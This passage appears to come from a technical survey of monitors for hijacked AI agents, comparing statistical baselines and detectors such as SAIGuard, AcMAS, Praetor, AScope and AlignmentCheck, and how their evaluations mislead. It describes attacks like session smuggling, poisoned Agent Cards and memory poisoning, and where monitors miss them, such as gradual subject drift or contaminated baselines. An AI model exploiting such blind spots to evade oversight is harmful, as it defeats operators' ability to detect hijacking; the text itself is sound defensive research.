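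The operator has to set k and the alarm level from harmless traffic, like any other threshold. Harmless sessions often include a few very long ones, which can pull the average score above zero even when the median session scores zero. If the average exceeds k, the sum will climb until it raises a false alarm. One extreme session can also push the sum so high that it stays above the alarm level for weeks, so the operator may want to cap each session's contribution.

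The order and grouping of sessions matter too. Keeping a separate sum for each partner prevents normal sessions with other partners from hiding one partner's excess. A shared sum can cover a whole population of agents.

### New agents without history

A new agent has no past traces, and a small baseline gives misleading scores. With ten past calls and ten possible tools, add-one smoothing assigns a probability of 1/20, or a surprise of only 4.3 bits, to a tool the agent has never used. An alarm set at 8 bits for established agents would never go off for the new one.

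The operator can instead start from the agent's role. A simple estimate mixes the agent's own calls with the role's usual share of the tool, q:

p = (c + m × q) / (n + m)

Here c is the agent's number of calls to the tool, n is its total number of calls, and m is the number of calls' weight given to the role's history. Suppose research shows that agents in this role make a purchase in 1 of every 500 calls after a request for news. With m = 50, a purchase by the new agent after ten calls has a surprise of 9.2 bits, close to the figure for an established agent. As the agent's own history grows, the role's history has less weight.

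A role baseline is less reliable when the agents in that role behave differently. Two research assistants with the same skills on their cards may ask very different numbers of questions. Until there is enough history to check how closely the agents match, limits on sensitive tools are more dependable than a deviation score.

Test tasks can provide some early evidence. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls each tool on an unfamiliar MCP server with made-up arguments before letting it handle real user data. An operator could send harmless test tasks to a new remote agent in the same way. But a malicious partner can behave well during the tests and change later. In the paper's simulations of such servers, the tests alone stopped 2.43% to 55% of attacks, depending on which language model judged the results.

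### Updates to models and tools

When an operator replaces an agent's language model, the new model may ask fewer questions, use tools in a different order or make several calls where the old one made one. The old baseline then flags harmless sessions and may also miss attacks that resemble the old model's behavior. Adding a tool causes a similar problem because the baseline contains no calls to it.

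Published tests provide little evidence of how detectors handle this. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), the test of one detector, Praetor, replaced 20% of the tools, but only in harmless traffic. Such a test can reveal extra false alarms but not missed attacks.

When the operator controls the update, the safest approach is to run the new version on test tasks and reviewed traffic first, then build a new baseline from the results and set a new threshold. The old baseline remains useful for sessions that the old version handled. If an outside partner changes its model without telling anyone, the client agent's operator can see only that the exchange has changed and has to ask the partner why.

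A baseline that updates after every session takes less work to maintain, but whatever happens in those sessions gradually becomes part of it. NIDES learned this way. Fernandez never changes its baseline, which keeps out both slow drift and legitimate updates. A sensible compromise is to keep the approved baseline fixed, compare it regularly with recent traffic and replace it only after a person has reviewed the difference.

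*Qualixar OS* automatically resets its graders' references when at least half of the graders drift at the same time, using trusted examples held back for this purpose. This makes sense if simultaneous drift usually has a harmless common cause. In an A2A system, however, several client agents may use the same remote agent, and a compromise of that agent could change them all at once, so simultaneous drift does not show that the cause is harmless. Rebuilding from trusted examples is still better than rebuilding from the recent traffic that raised the alarm.

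The last stage of MCPShield deals with servers that change after gaining an agent's trust. It records the first five calls to a server as a baseline. After every three further calls, it compares recent calls with that baseline. A language model rates the drift from 1 to 5 based on signs such as a new network address, a sudden rise in errors, access to a sensitive file and instructions in the tool's output. The default threshold for rejecting the server is 4.

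This stage stopped a further 1.43% to 26.73% of the attacks in which a server changed its behaviour, and none in the other five sets of attacks. These figures are low partly because the earlier stages had already stopped 61% to 90% of the changing servers. MCPShield as a whole wrongly flagged 2.35% to 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the language model. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of those errors came from the drift stage.

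Five calls make a very small baseline. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the operator runs the server locally and can record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. In A2A, a client agent's operator can't observe a remote agent that closely.

### History that already contains attacks

A team that starts monitoring today can't be sure that last month's traffic was clean. Unit 42's attacks left no errors in the logs, so similar attacks may have gone unnoticed.

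The robust z-score tolerates some attacks in the history. Suppose nine past sessions had 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 log rows, and a tenth was an attack with 17. The median is still 2 and the MAD is still 1, so another session with 17 rows again scores 10.1. An ordinary z-score uses the mean and the standard deviation, which the attack raises to 3.5 and 4.8. The same session would then score only 2.8 and fall below a threshold of 3. The robust z-score fails completely once attacks make up half of the history.

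Surprise scores are much less protected against bad entries in the history. A single past purchase after a request for news lowers the score of the next such purchase from 9.0 to 8.0 bits, and five lower it to 6.4. The operator should therefore check every past use of a sensitive tool by hand before using the history. This is usually feasible because such calls are rare in the situations that matter.

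For the remaining sessions, the operator can build a first baseline, review the sessions that score highest against it, remove any confirmed attacks and recalculate the baseline. The review is needed because many high-scoring sessions would be unusual but harmless, and removing them would make the monitor raise false alarms about similar sessions later.

Some contamination may be undetectable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious document that alters an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. If the team collects its history after the memory has been altered, the influenced behaviour becomes part of the baseline. The team can compare that baseline with test runs that use an empty memory and trusted partners, since these don't depend on the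 old traffic.

### Which score detects which attack

In the table, the z-scores and the surprise of the purchase come from the worked example. The other entries are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Robust z-score of log rows | Surprise of tool calls | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cumulative sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled data leak | Detects it (10.1) | Weak: the calls go to a usual partner | May rise if messages to the partner crowd out other calls | Detects it at once |
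| Smuggled purchase | Misses it (1.35) | Detects it (9.0 bits) | Weak for one purchase among many calls | Detects it only after repetition |
| Poisoned Agent Card | Misses it | Detects it if the baseline includes destinations | Weak for one transfer | Misses it |
| Altered messages | Misses them | Misses them unless they cause an unusual call | Misses them unless they change the use of tools | Misses them |
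| Relayed instruction | Often misses it | Detects it if the baseline includes the tool's target | Weak for one call | Often misses it |

Row counts and surprise each catch what the other misses in the two smuggling attacks, so a monitor beside the client agent should calculate both. For poisoned cards and relayed instructions, the choice of feature matters more than the formula, because a baseline that records only the tool's name would give the resulting calls a low score. All four scores provide little evidence of an attack that changes the content of an answer but not the agent's actions.

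A high score can also have a harmless cause. A user may ask the financial assistant, for the first time, to read the news and buy shares in the most promising company. That purchase scores the same 9.0 bits as the smuggled one. An honest research assistant that needs several clarifications can produce as many log rows as the data leak. Gosmar and Dahl's behavioural check flagged every conversation with legitimate repeated questions.

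Zhou and colleagues include this distinction in their instructions for the model that judges drift: "Changes alone are not malicious". They tell the model to give a high rating only when a tool's behaviour conflicts with its description or has risky side effects, criteria that a statistical score cannot take into account.

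## Detectors that learn normal communication or judge purpose

Counts of messages and tool calls can't show whether an unusual action was what the user wanted, or whether an ordinary-looking message has changed how an agent handles its task. To detect these cases, researchers have tried using the state of every agent in a group, the internal workings of a language model, events in the operating system, or the user's original request. An operator can collect much of this evidence from its own agents but very little from an outside partner's, so whether it can use a detector often depends on the access the detector needs.

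### Simulating a message before delivery

SAIGuard, which Shi and colleagues published in June 2026, estimates what a message would do to a group of agents before any of them reads it. Most earlier detectors for such groups wait for harmful output and then isolate the agent that produced it, by which time a tool call may already have leaked data. SAIGuard works in four steps:

1. SAIGuard computes embeddings of each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages. It does the same for the new message, which it attaches to the recipient only.
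2. A graph neural network, a program that updates each point in a network from its neighbours, spreads the effect along the links between agents. Each layer stands for one round of communication. Shi and colleagues used two layers, so the simulation reaches agents up to two links away.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole group. Its training data contained only harmless runs, so it reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly.
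4. SAIGuard flags the message if the reconstruction error for any agent, or for the group, exceeds a threshold based on the median and MAD of harmless runs.

SAIGuard blocks a flagged message that comes from outside the group. If a flagged message came from an honest agent but someone altered it on the way, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again.

Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight agents in four arrangements, with GPT-4o-mini as the default model. They compared SAIGuard with six methods that look for abnormal agents after the agents have responded. XG-Guard had the lowest average attack success rate of the six.

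| Attack | Success with no defence | With XG-Guard | With SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Almost all of SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard comes from tool attacks and memory poisoning. The two methods barely differ on prompt injection, which is the closest of the four attacks to session smuggling. SAIGuard did keep the group more useful, with an average task accuracy of 89.8% compared with 80.1% for XG-Guard.

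On the memory-poisoning data, SAIGuard had 99.0% recall, 98.4% precision and an F1 of 98.7%. Removing the simulation lowered the F1 only to 96.0%, so most of the detection came from comparing messages and agent states with harmless history. The study's five metrics do not include a false-positive rate or running time, so an operator cannot tell how many harmless messages SAIGuard would delay, or for how long.

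A company can supply the roles, memories, tools and histories of its own agents, but not those of the research assistant, because A2A hides them. The company could still treat the assistant as an outside source and simulate how each message from the assistant would affect the company's own agents.

### Comparing a model's internal states

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look for signs of an attack inside the language model. Their detector, AcMAS, uses activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. It takes the final layer's activations at the last token of an agent's response, scales them to a standard length and compares them with an average from harmless runs:

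score = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The default threshold is 0.12, so a response with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.10 and passes, while one with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.15 and triggers an alert.

The tests spanned five datasets and covered manipulated tool outputs, poisoned memories and prompt injections written to resemble ordinary queries. The main results are for agents running the open model gpt-oss-20b, with up to 40% of them compromised. When the agents worked in coordinated rounds, AcMAS averaged an F1 of 0.94, a recall of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. G-Safeguard, the best of four comparison methods, averaged an F1 of 0.71. It learns from labelled examples to spot harmful agents in a graph of the group's messages.

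AcMAS did almost as well when agents worked at their own pace, as A2A agents do, with an F1 of 0.93 and a false-positive rate of 0.06. The paper's abstract gives a rival F1 of 0.38 in this setting, which matches the average of G-Safeguard and a weaker method. G-Safeguard alone averages 0.43 in the full table.

Detection takes about 3 milliseconds per response on a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 0.2% of the model's running time. After an alert, AcMAS can push the activations back towards the harmless average and generate the response again, which adds 185 milliseconds. On questions that needed several agents' contributions, groups corrected this way gave exactly the right answer 61.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% without an attack. When G-Safeguard isolated suspicious agents instead, the figure was 35.5%.

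AcMAS can raise far too many false alarms when the task changes. It flagged every harmless response in a tool-use test when its average was built from common-sense questions. The false-positive rate fell to 7% only after Xu and colleagues added 300 harmless traces from the new task. They say discarding the old average and starting again takes 50 to 100 traces. An operator who gives the financial assistant a new kind of work could therefore get an alert on every session until enough harmless traces exist.

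It is also unclear what AcMAS detected, because the activations may partly reflect the agents' system instructions. In the paper's example of memory poisoning, the compromised agents have different system instructions from the normal ones, telling them to rely on supplied passages and persuade the other agents. A smuggling attack leaves the financial assistant's system instructions unchanged, so it might be harder to detect with AcMAS.

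A detector of this kind can also wrongly flag an agent that has read an injection but not obeyed it. *The Agent Knew* (2026) addresses this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in the outputs of agents' tools. The study trained a detector on labelled tool calls and counted a call as harmless if the agent had read an injection but not followed it. For attack goals absent from the training data, the detector scored 0.995 on Gemma-4 and 0.93 on gpt-oss, where 1 is perfect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) makes the same distinction by scoring successful and failed attacks separately. A defender comparing products should ask for both scores.

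The client's operator cannot obtain the activations of another organisation's agent, and a malicious partner could supply false ones. But session smuggling changes the behaviour of the client's own agent, the financial assistant. The operator can monitor that agent's activations if it runs on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but usually can't if it uses a commercial model through an ordinary API.

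Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could shift the activations gradually. When agents work in coordinated rounds, AcMAS updates its average with responses it judged normal, so undetected attacks could distort it. Turning the updates off lowered the F1 from 0.95 to 0.87 on one dataset. The version for agents working at their own pace never updates its average, yet it reached 0.93 on the same dataset.

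The results for SAIGuard and AcMAS can't be ranked against each other, even though both studies used the PoisonRAG dataset to test memory poisoning. With G-Safeguard as the defence, 39.7% of these attacks succeeded in Shi and colleagues' tests, but only 6% in Xu and colleagues' tests. The studies used different models and set up the attacks separately, and these differences evidently affected the results more than the choice between many defences.

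### Learning which actions may follow one another

Praetor, which Dang published in April 2026 for agents with structured workflows, learns normal behaviour as an automaton, a state machine like the one Lotfi and colleagues built for A2A. It adds guards that use embeddings to check the arguments of each tool call.

Suppose that in every harmless trace of a news request, the financial assistant contacts the research assistant, receives a reply and answers the user. An automaton learned from those traces would reject a purchase after the reply. The data leak is harder to catch because clarifying questions form a loop, and a simple automaton that permits a loop permits any number of repetitions. The guards would have to detect that the financial assistant's replies contained the wrong kind of information.

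*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audited eleven detector evaluations, and only Praetor's included adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the defence. Praetor's evaluation measured how often attacks still succeeded, how often harmless tasks failed, and the delay. An operator can judge a blocking system better from these outcomes than from an F1 score. However, the harmless traces came from one benchmark and the attacks from another, so some of Praetor's apparent success could come from differences between the benchmarks.

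An automaton suits a fixed workflow, such as processing invoices. For an assistant that takes open-ended requests, the operator would have to either permit so many moves that the automaton would restrict little, or accept that it would block some legitimate work.

### Linking agent calls to system events

An agent's log might show that the agent ran a script but not which files the script read or where it sent them. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent's log with the operating system's record of processes, files and network connections. Its system, AScope, matches the two records by time and joins them into a graph, so an investigator can follow an instruction from a message to a tool call, a file and a network address.

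In the paper's example, an instruction hidden in an outside email causes a planning agent to request employee addresses from a data agent and another agent to then send those employees phishing messages. The database query and the messages each look ordinary on their own, but the path connecting them to that email reveals the attack.

AScope uses a language model to find sensitive items, such as passwords, in each event. It then calculates a risk score:

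event risk = total sensitivity of the items × weight of the operation × (1 + β)

The term β is an extra penalty for a destination outside the trusted list, and is zero otherwise. AScope adds up the risks along each path, giving less weight to earlier events. It then uses a language model a second time, as a supervisor, to review the riskiest paths. The supervisor checks whether the actions fit the user's request and the agent's declared plan, whether sensitive data reaches an untrusted destination, and whether any step gains unauthorised privileges.

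Cai and colleagues built ten attack scenarios in five multi-agent applications, each with about 2,000 log entries. They marked 72 malicious nodes (agents, processes, files or network addresses) and 23 complete attack paths by hand. AScope found 55 of the nodes and raised two false alarms, for a recall of 76.4% and an F1 of 85.3%. It did worse on complete paths, recovering 13 of the 23, for an F1 of 66.7%.

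These results depended on the graph. The same language model, applying the same policy to the raw logs, found malicious nodes with an F1 of only 21.9%. Qwen3Guard, a content filter, reached 35.8%, and G-Safeguard reached 9.5%. Every scenario contained an attack, so the test did not measure the false-positive rate on harmless sessions.

The search for sensitive items is a weak point. In a separate test, the model with the best F1 found only 54.4% of them. Missing a password lowers the risk score of its path, so the path may never reach the supervisor.

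Cai and colleagues also compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, a purpose check from Meta, on 645 recorded AgentDojo traces. Every trace contained an injection, and 288 of the attacks had succeeded. Both methods worked from the agents' logs because the benchmark has no operating-system records. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Method | Successful attacks flagged (of 288) | Failed attacks flagged (of 357) | F1 |
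|---|---|---|---|
| AScope | 284 (98.6%) | 81 (22.7%) | 87.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 284 (98.6%) | 35 (9.8%) | 93.6% |

Without system events, AScope's extra machinery produced only extra alerts. An operator who can't collect those events has little reason to choose it.

AScope takes 52 to 197 seconds to analyze a scenario, depending on the language model, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to stopping a purchase. It also needs system records from the machines that run the agents, and it can't get them from the research assistant's machine. The client's records would help most with a poisoned Agent Card, because the network log shows where the booking data went. They would help less with the smuggled share purchase, where the connection probably goes to the usual broker and the evidence is in the tool call.

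### Comparing instructions with the original task

Unit 42 recommends context grounding as a defense against session smuggling. The method needs only the user's request and the remote agent's messages. When the client agent opens a session, it records the intent of the user's request as a task anchor. It then compares every later instruction from the remote agent with the anchor and ends the session if one departs too far from it. Unit 42 doesn't specify how to measure the departure and reports no test of the method.

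One option is to calculate the cosine similarity between embeddings of the anchor and each message. This measures whether the two texts share a subject, not whether the partner needs the information it asks for. Suppose the user has asked for AI market news. If the research assistant asks which sectors to cover, the question should score high. A question about which time zone to use for closing prices is equally harmless but could score low, because the anchor isn't about time zones. A question about which shares the user owns could score high because it concerns the stock market, although the assistant doesn't need the answer to write a general briefing.

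A gradual change of subject is harder still. The similarities below are invented, with an alarm for any value under 0.6.

| Subject of the research assistant's question | Similarity to the task anchor | Similarity to the previous question |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors to cover | 0.82 | – |
| Companies the user follows | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Shares the user owns | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Size of each holding | 0.54 | 0.88 |
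| The assistant's trading tools | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A check that compares each question with the previous one never raises an alarm, because every step is small. Comparing each question with a fixed anchor works better, but it raises the alarm only at the fourth question, after the financial assistant has revealed which shares the user owns. Raising the alarm level to 0.7 would catch the third question but might also end the session over the question about the time zone. Restricting what the financial assistant may send would reduce the damage.

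A similarity check might also miss the smuggled instruction to buy shares, because buying shares is close in subject to market news. The user asked only to be informed, so catching the instruction requires a judgement about the action.

### Checking whether each action serves the user

AlignmentCheck makes that judgement with a general-purpose language model, which is prompted with worked examples instead of specially trained. It is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of protections for agents. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and checks whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck flags the whole trace if any step is suspicious.

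In the version tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, the model reads the names and arguments of tool calls but not their results. An instruction hidden in a result therefore can't influence the judgement directly, though it could still reach the model if the agent copied it into an argument. A general language model that inspects the incoming messages lacks this protection.

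In the smuggling example, AlignmentCheck would receive a request for news followed by an order for ten shares, which is a clear mismatch. It should also accept a message to the research assistant that lists sectors, but flag one that contains the user's portfolio. If the subject changes gradually, AlignmentCheck still compares each action with the user's request.

However, if the judging model can't read the research assistant's questions, it may judge that a reply giving a time zone serves no purpose. Including the questions would supply the missing context but also let the attacker address the judging model. Both points are inferences from how the detector works, because the published tests used injected tool outputs, not conversations between agents.

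The number of alerts depends heavily on the choice of language model. Across 4,987 failed attacks on AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% with Llama 3.3 70B and 6.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A classifier trained on the text of AgentDojo traces flagged 30.8%. When attacks are rare, most of AlignmentCheck's alerts can still be false.

An alert on a failed attack can still be useful. If the research assistant tried to obtain the portfolio and the financial assistant refused, there was no leak to stop, but the operator has a good reason to stop working with the research assistant. A system that blocks actions should react only to harmful ones, but a system that reviews partners should also record failed attempts.

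AlignmentCheck calls the language model once per step, and each call includes the current action and all earlier ones. A 20-step session therefore takes 20 calls, which together cover 210 actions, counting repeats (1 + 2 + … + 20). An operator could reduce the cost and delay by checking only sensitive tools and messages that leave the company, but might then miss a harmful action elsewhere.

### Choosing by access, delay and explanation

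A purpose check is usually the easiest of these designs to adopt for an operator whose agents deal with outside partners, because it uses records the client already has. The others become worthwhile when the operator controls the whole group of agents, hosts the model, runs a fixed workflow or can collect system events. The explanations in the table are partly inferred from how each design works.

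| Design | Access needed | Delay | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIGuard | Role, memory, tools and history of every agent in the group | Holds each message before delivery; no published running time | Which agent's state was abnormal, or that the group's was, but no reason in words |
| AcMAS | Activations of a model the operator hosts | About 3 milliseconds after each response | A distance from normal, with no reason |
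| Praetor | Traces of normal tool calls in a structured workflow | A check on each call | The move or argument that the learned behaviour doesn't permit |
| AScope | Agent logs and operating-system records | 52 to 197 seconds per scenario | A path of linked events and a short written account of the evidence |
| Context grounding | The user's request and the remote agent's messages | A comparison for each message; speed depends on the method | The message that departed from the task |
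| AlignmentCheck | The user's request and the client agent's tool calls | One call to a language model per step | The action that doesn't appear to serve the request |

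## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's published score reflects the sessions its developers chose for the test. An operator's traffic will probably contain far fewer attacks and may involve different tools and tasks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Mahmoud Abbasi, Juan Núñez and Amin Shahraki, October 2026) measures how much these differences matter.

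They began by auditing eleven evaluations of detectors that work from agents' traces. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of each test set that mixed attacked and harmless sessions. The highest share comes from Zavrak's evaluation of a detector called MCPShield, which is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' tool of the same name. One of the test sets in *Agent-Sentry* contains 544 attacks and 126 harmless traces. None of the eleven evaluations varied the share of attacks, and six didn't test on a second benchmark or data source. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

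Filling a test set with attacks is a reasonable way to measure recall, since a set of 500 sessions with 2% attacks would contain only ten attacks. But precision measured on the attack-filled set doesn't apply to traffic where attacks are rare.

### The detectors and their thresholds

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests, mainly on AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's benchmark of synthetic traces. They trained on 8,775 traces and tested on 831 attacked and 825 harmless ones. The harmless traces included 225 that the benchmark's creators had designed to look suspicious. The tests compared six designs:

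- The behaviour model applies logistic regression to ten features, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the tools' outputs.
- The combined model adds counts of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order, along with the ten features.
- The embedding model works from an embedding of each step's text. It follows the design of DriftNet, a detector whose code Pinjari and Saint-Germain have not released.
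- The text model looks only at which words and pairs of words appear in the trace.
- AlignmentCheck, Meta's purpose check, needed no training on either benchmark.

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold at the score that 80% of the attacks in the training data reached, and they never adjusted it on the test data. For AlignmentCheck, they kept the decision rule that Meta released.

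### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose an operator checks N sessions. The number of attacked sessions is N × prevalence, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The number of harmless sessions is N × (1 − prevalence), and the detector flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

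The combined model had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of sessions are attacked, 1,000 sessions include 20 attacked and 980 harmless ones. The model flags about 15 of the attacked sessions (20 × 0.771) and about 188 of the harmless ones (980 × 0.192). Its precision is therefore 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

Yet this model has a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. AUROC compares sessions in pairs, one attacked and one harmless, so it doesn't change when harmless sessions outnumber attacked ones by 49 to 1. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to other proportions of attacked sessions.

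| Prevalence | True alerts per 1,000 sessions | False alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 77 | 173 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 0.076 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 192 | 0.004 |

The test set was almost evenly divided between attacked and harmless traces, so simply counting alerts would have given a precision of about 0.80.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument using the example of a small computer network that produced a million audit records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, lowering its recall to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits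 a detector's usefulness much more than its recall does.

Axelsson also expected people to start ignoring a system whose alarms are mostly false. The evidence came from power station and factory control rooms, where operators seemed to lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. At 2% prevalence, 92% of the combined model's alerts would be false. Making half of them real would require reducing the model's false-positive rate from 19.2% to 1.6% without losing any recall.

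The next table compares the detectors on AgentDrift at 2% prevalence.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 0.054 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 0.073 |
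| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 0.054 |
| Text model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | 1.000 |

The sequence model has only a slightly higher AUROC than the combined model, but it raises about a quarter as many false alerts. The text model's apparently excellent result reflects how the test data were written.

Nobody knows what share of agent sessions are hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues chose a range of 1% to 10%, and the size of their test data determined the lower end. Unit 42 had not seen agent session smuggling in real attacks, so 2% may be much too high for that attack. An operator should therefore calculate a detector's precision at several prevalences.

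The lack of an alert is also weaker evidence that a session is safe than it may appear. At 2% prevalence, the combined model leaves 796 of 1,000 sessions unflagged, and four or five of those are attacks. An unflagged session has a 0.6% chance of being an attack, down from 2% before the check.

### Harmless sessions that resemble attacks

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The combined model flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless traffic were ordinary and 0.039 if all of it looked suspicious. The reported precision of 0.076 comes from a test set where 27% of the harmless traces were designed to look suspicious.

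The detector will raise more false alerts than the operator expects if difficult harmless sessions, such as a request for both news and a share purchase, are more common in real traffic than in the test. Testing mostly on difficult cases could also make the detector look worse than it would be in real use.

The number of harmless sessions in the test matters too. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a monitor that uses rules to select actions for a language model to review. The final version wrongly flagged 3 of 40 safe runs (7.5%) in the data used to tune it, 8 of 33 (24.2%) in a validation set and 4 of 68 (5.9%) in the final test set. At 2% prevalence, the validation results imply a precision of about 6%, and the test results about 20%. An operator who saw only one of these sets could easily make the wrong decision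 about whether to use the monitor.

A perfect result on a small test set is uncertain. If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If 2% of sessions are hijacked and the detector catches 80% of them, a 3% false-positive rate would make about two thirds of its alerts false.

### Tools the detector has never seen

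Operators regularly give agents new tools, which may not appear in the detector's training data. Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test set that use a tool from the training data. If 600 of 1,000 test calls use such tools, tool coverage is 60%. In this study, a tool counts as known only if it appears in the harmless training traces.

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examines machine learning for finding network intrusions. Abbasi and colleagues cite it for the point that anomaly detection doesn't fit the usual closed-world assumption that a system will only meet the kinds of cases it was trained on.

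To measure the effect of new tools on the detectors, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test traces and changed nothing else.

| Detector | AUROC at 100% coverage | AUROC at 0% coverage | False-positive rate at 100% coverage | False-positive rate at 0% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
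| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence model ranked sessions best and the behaviour model worst when every tool was known, but the order reversed when no tool was known. The detectors became equally good when coverage was between about 78% and 48%, so the simplest detector could already match the others in a deployment where half the calls go to new tools. The thresholds also stopped working, and at zero coverage the sequence model would flag almost three quarters of harmless sessions.

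The cause was an input that the models had never learned to use. The sequence model replaces each unfamiliar tool with an "unknown" marker, but every tool in its training data was known, so the marker never appeared in training. The marker happened to raise scores, which made harmless sessions look like attacks. The combined model had a similar problem when all its tool counts were zero.

A technique called dropout fixes much of this. During training, Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced one tool in five with the "unknown" marker, so the sequence model learned to rely on other evidence when a tool was unknown. The retrained model's AUROC was 0.943 with every tool known and 0.794 with none known, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. With no tools known, it still ranked sessions slightly worse than the behaviour model did.

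Dropout can't make a threshold reliable in every setting. The embedding model has no "unknown" marker because it can represent a new tool's name by its meaning. When Abbasi and colleagues trained this model without the banking traces and then tested it on them, its AUROC was still 0.917, but its recall fell to 34.5%. The model still ranked the sessions in nearly the right order, but all the scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

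An operator might try to correct the shift by using unlabelled local sessions to choose a threshold that produces the same number of alerts as before. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 sessions. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence model's recall dropped to between 12.3% and 27.3%, depending on the domain. The correction kept the number of alerts manageable, but it couldn't improve how the model ranked sessions.

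AlignmentCheck also depends on tool names, because its language model uses them to identify what an action does. Hiding every name lowered its AUROC with Llama 3.3 70B from 0.856 to 0.765. Descriptive names may therefore help a purpose check to assess new tools.

AgentDrift is an extreme case because its five domains share no tools. On recorded AgentDojo traces, holding out one environment at a time did not consistently reverse the ranking of the simpler detectors. Unlike in Zavrak's experiment, new tasks alone made little difference on AgentDrift, where all tasks in a domain use the same tools.

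Tool coverage can also be misleading in an A2A system. If the financial assistant contacts every remote agent through the same messaging tool, adding an unfamiliar partner leaves coverage at 100%. The operator should also measure how many test sessions involve partners absent from the training data.

### Testing on a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo. According to the US standards agency NIST, AgentDojo has four simulated settings (office work, travel, Slack and banking), and an attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The test used recorded runs of five older language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 2,294 successful attacks and 392 harmless traces. Only 7.5% of the tool calls used a tool from the AgentDrift training data.

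| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

After training on AgentDrift, all five detectors performed about as well as guessing. The combined model flagged 22.4% of harmless traces and 22.5% of successful attacks, so its alerts did not help distinguish between them. The control in the right-hand column shows that most of these designs can detect AgentDojo attacks when trained on similar data. The behaviour model did rather poorly even then, which suggests its features are weak on this benchmark.

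The experiment can't show what caused the failure because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, definitions of success and ways of producing traces. Abbasi and colleagues also tested transfer in only one direction.

AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. This may be because it judges whether an action serves the user and never reads the tools' outputs. These scores could be somewhat too high, because Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo.

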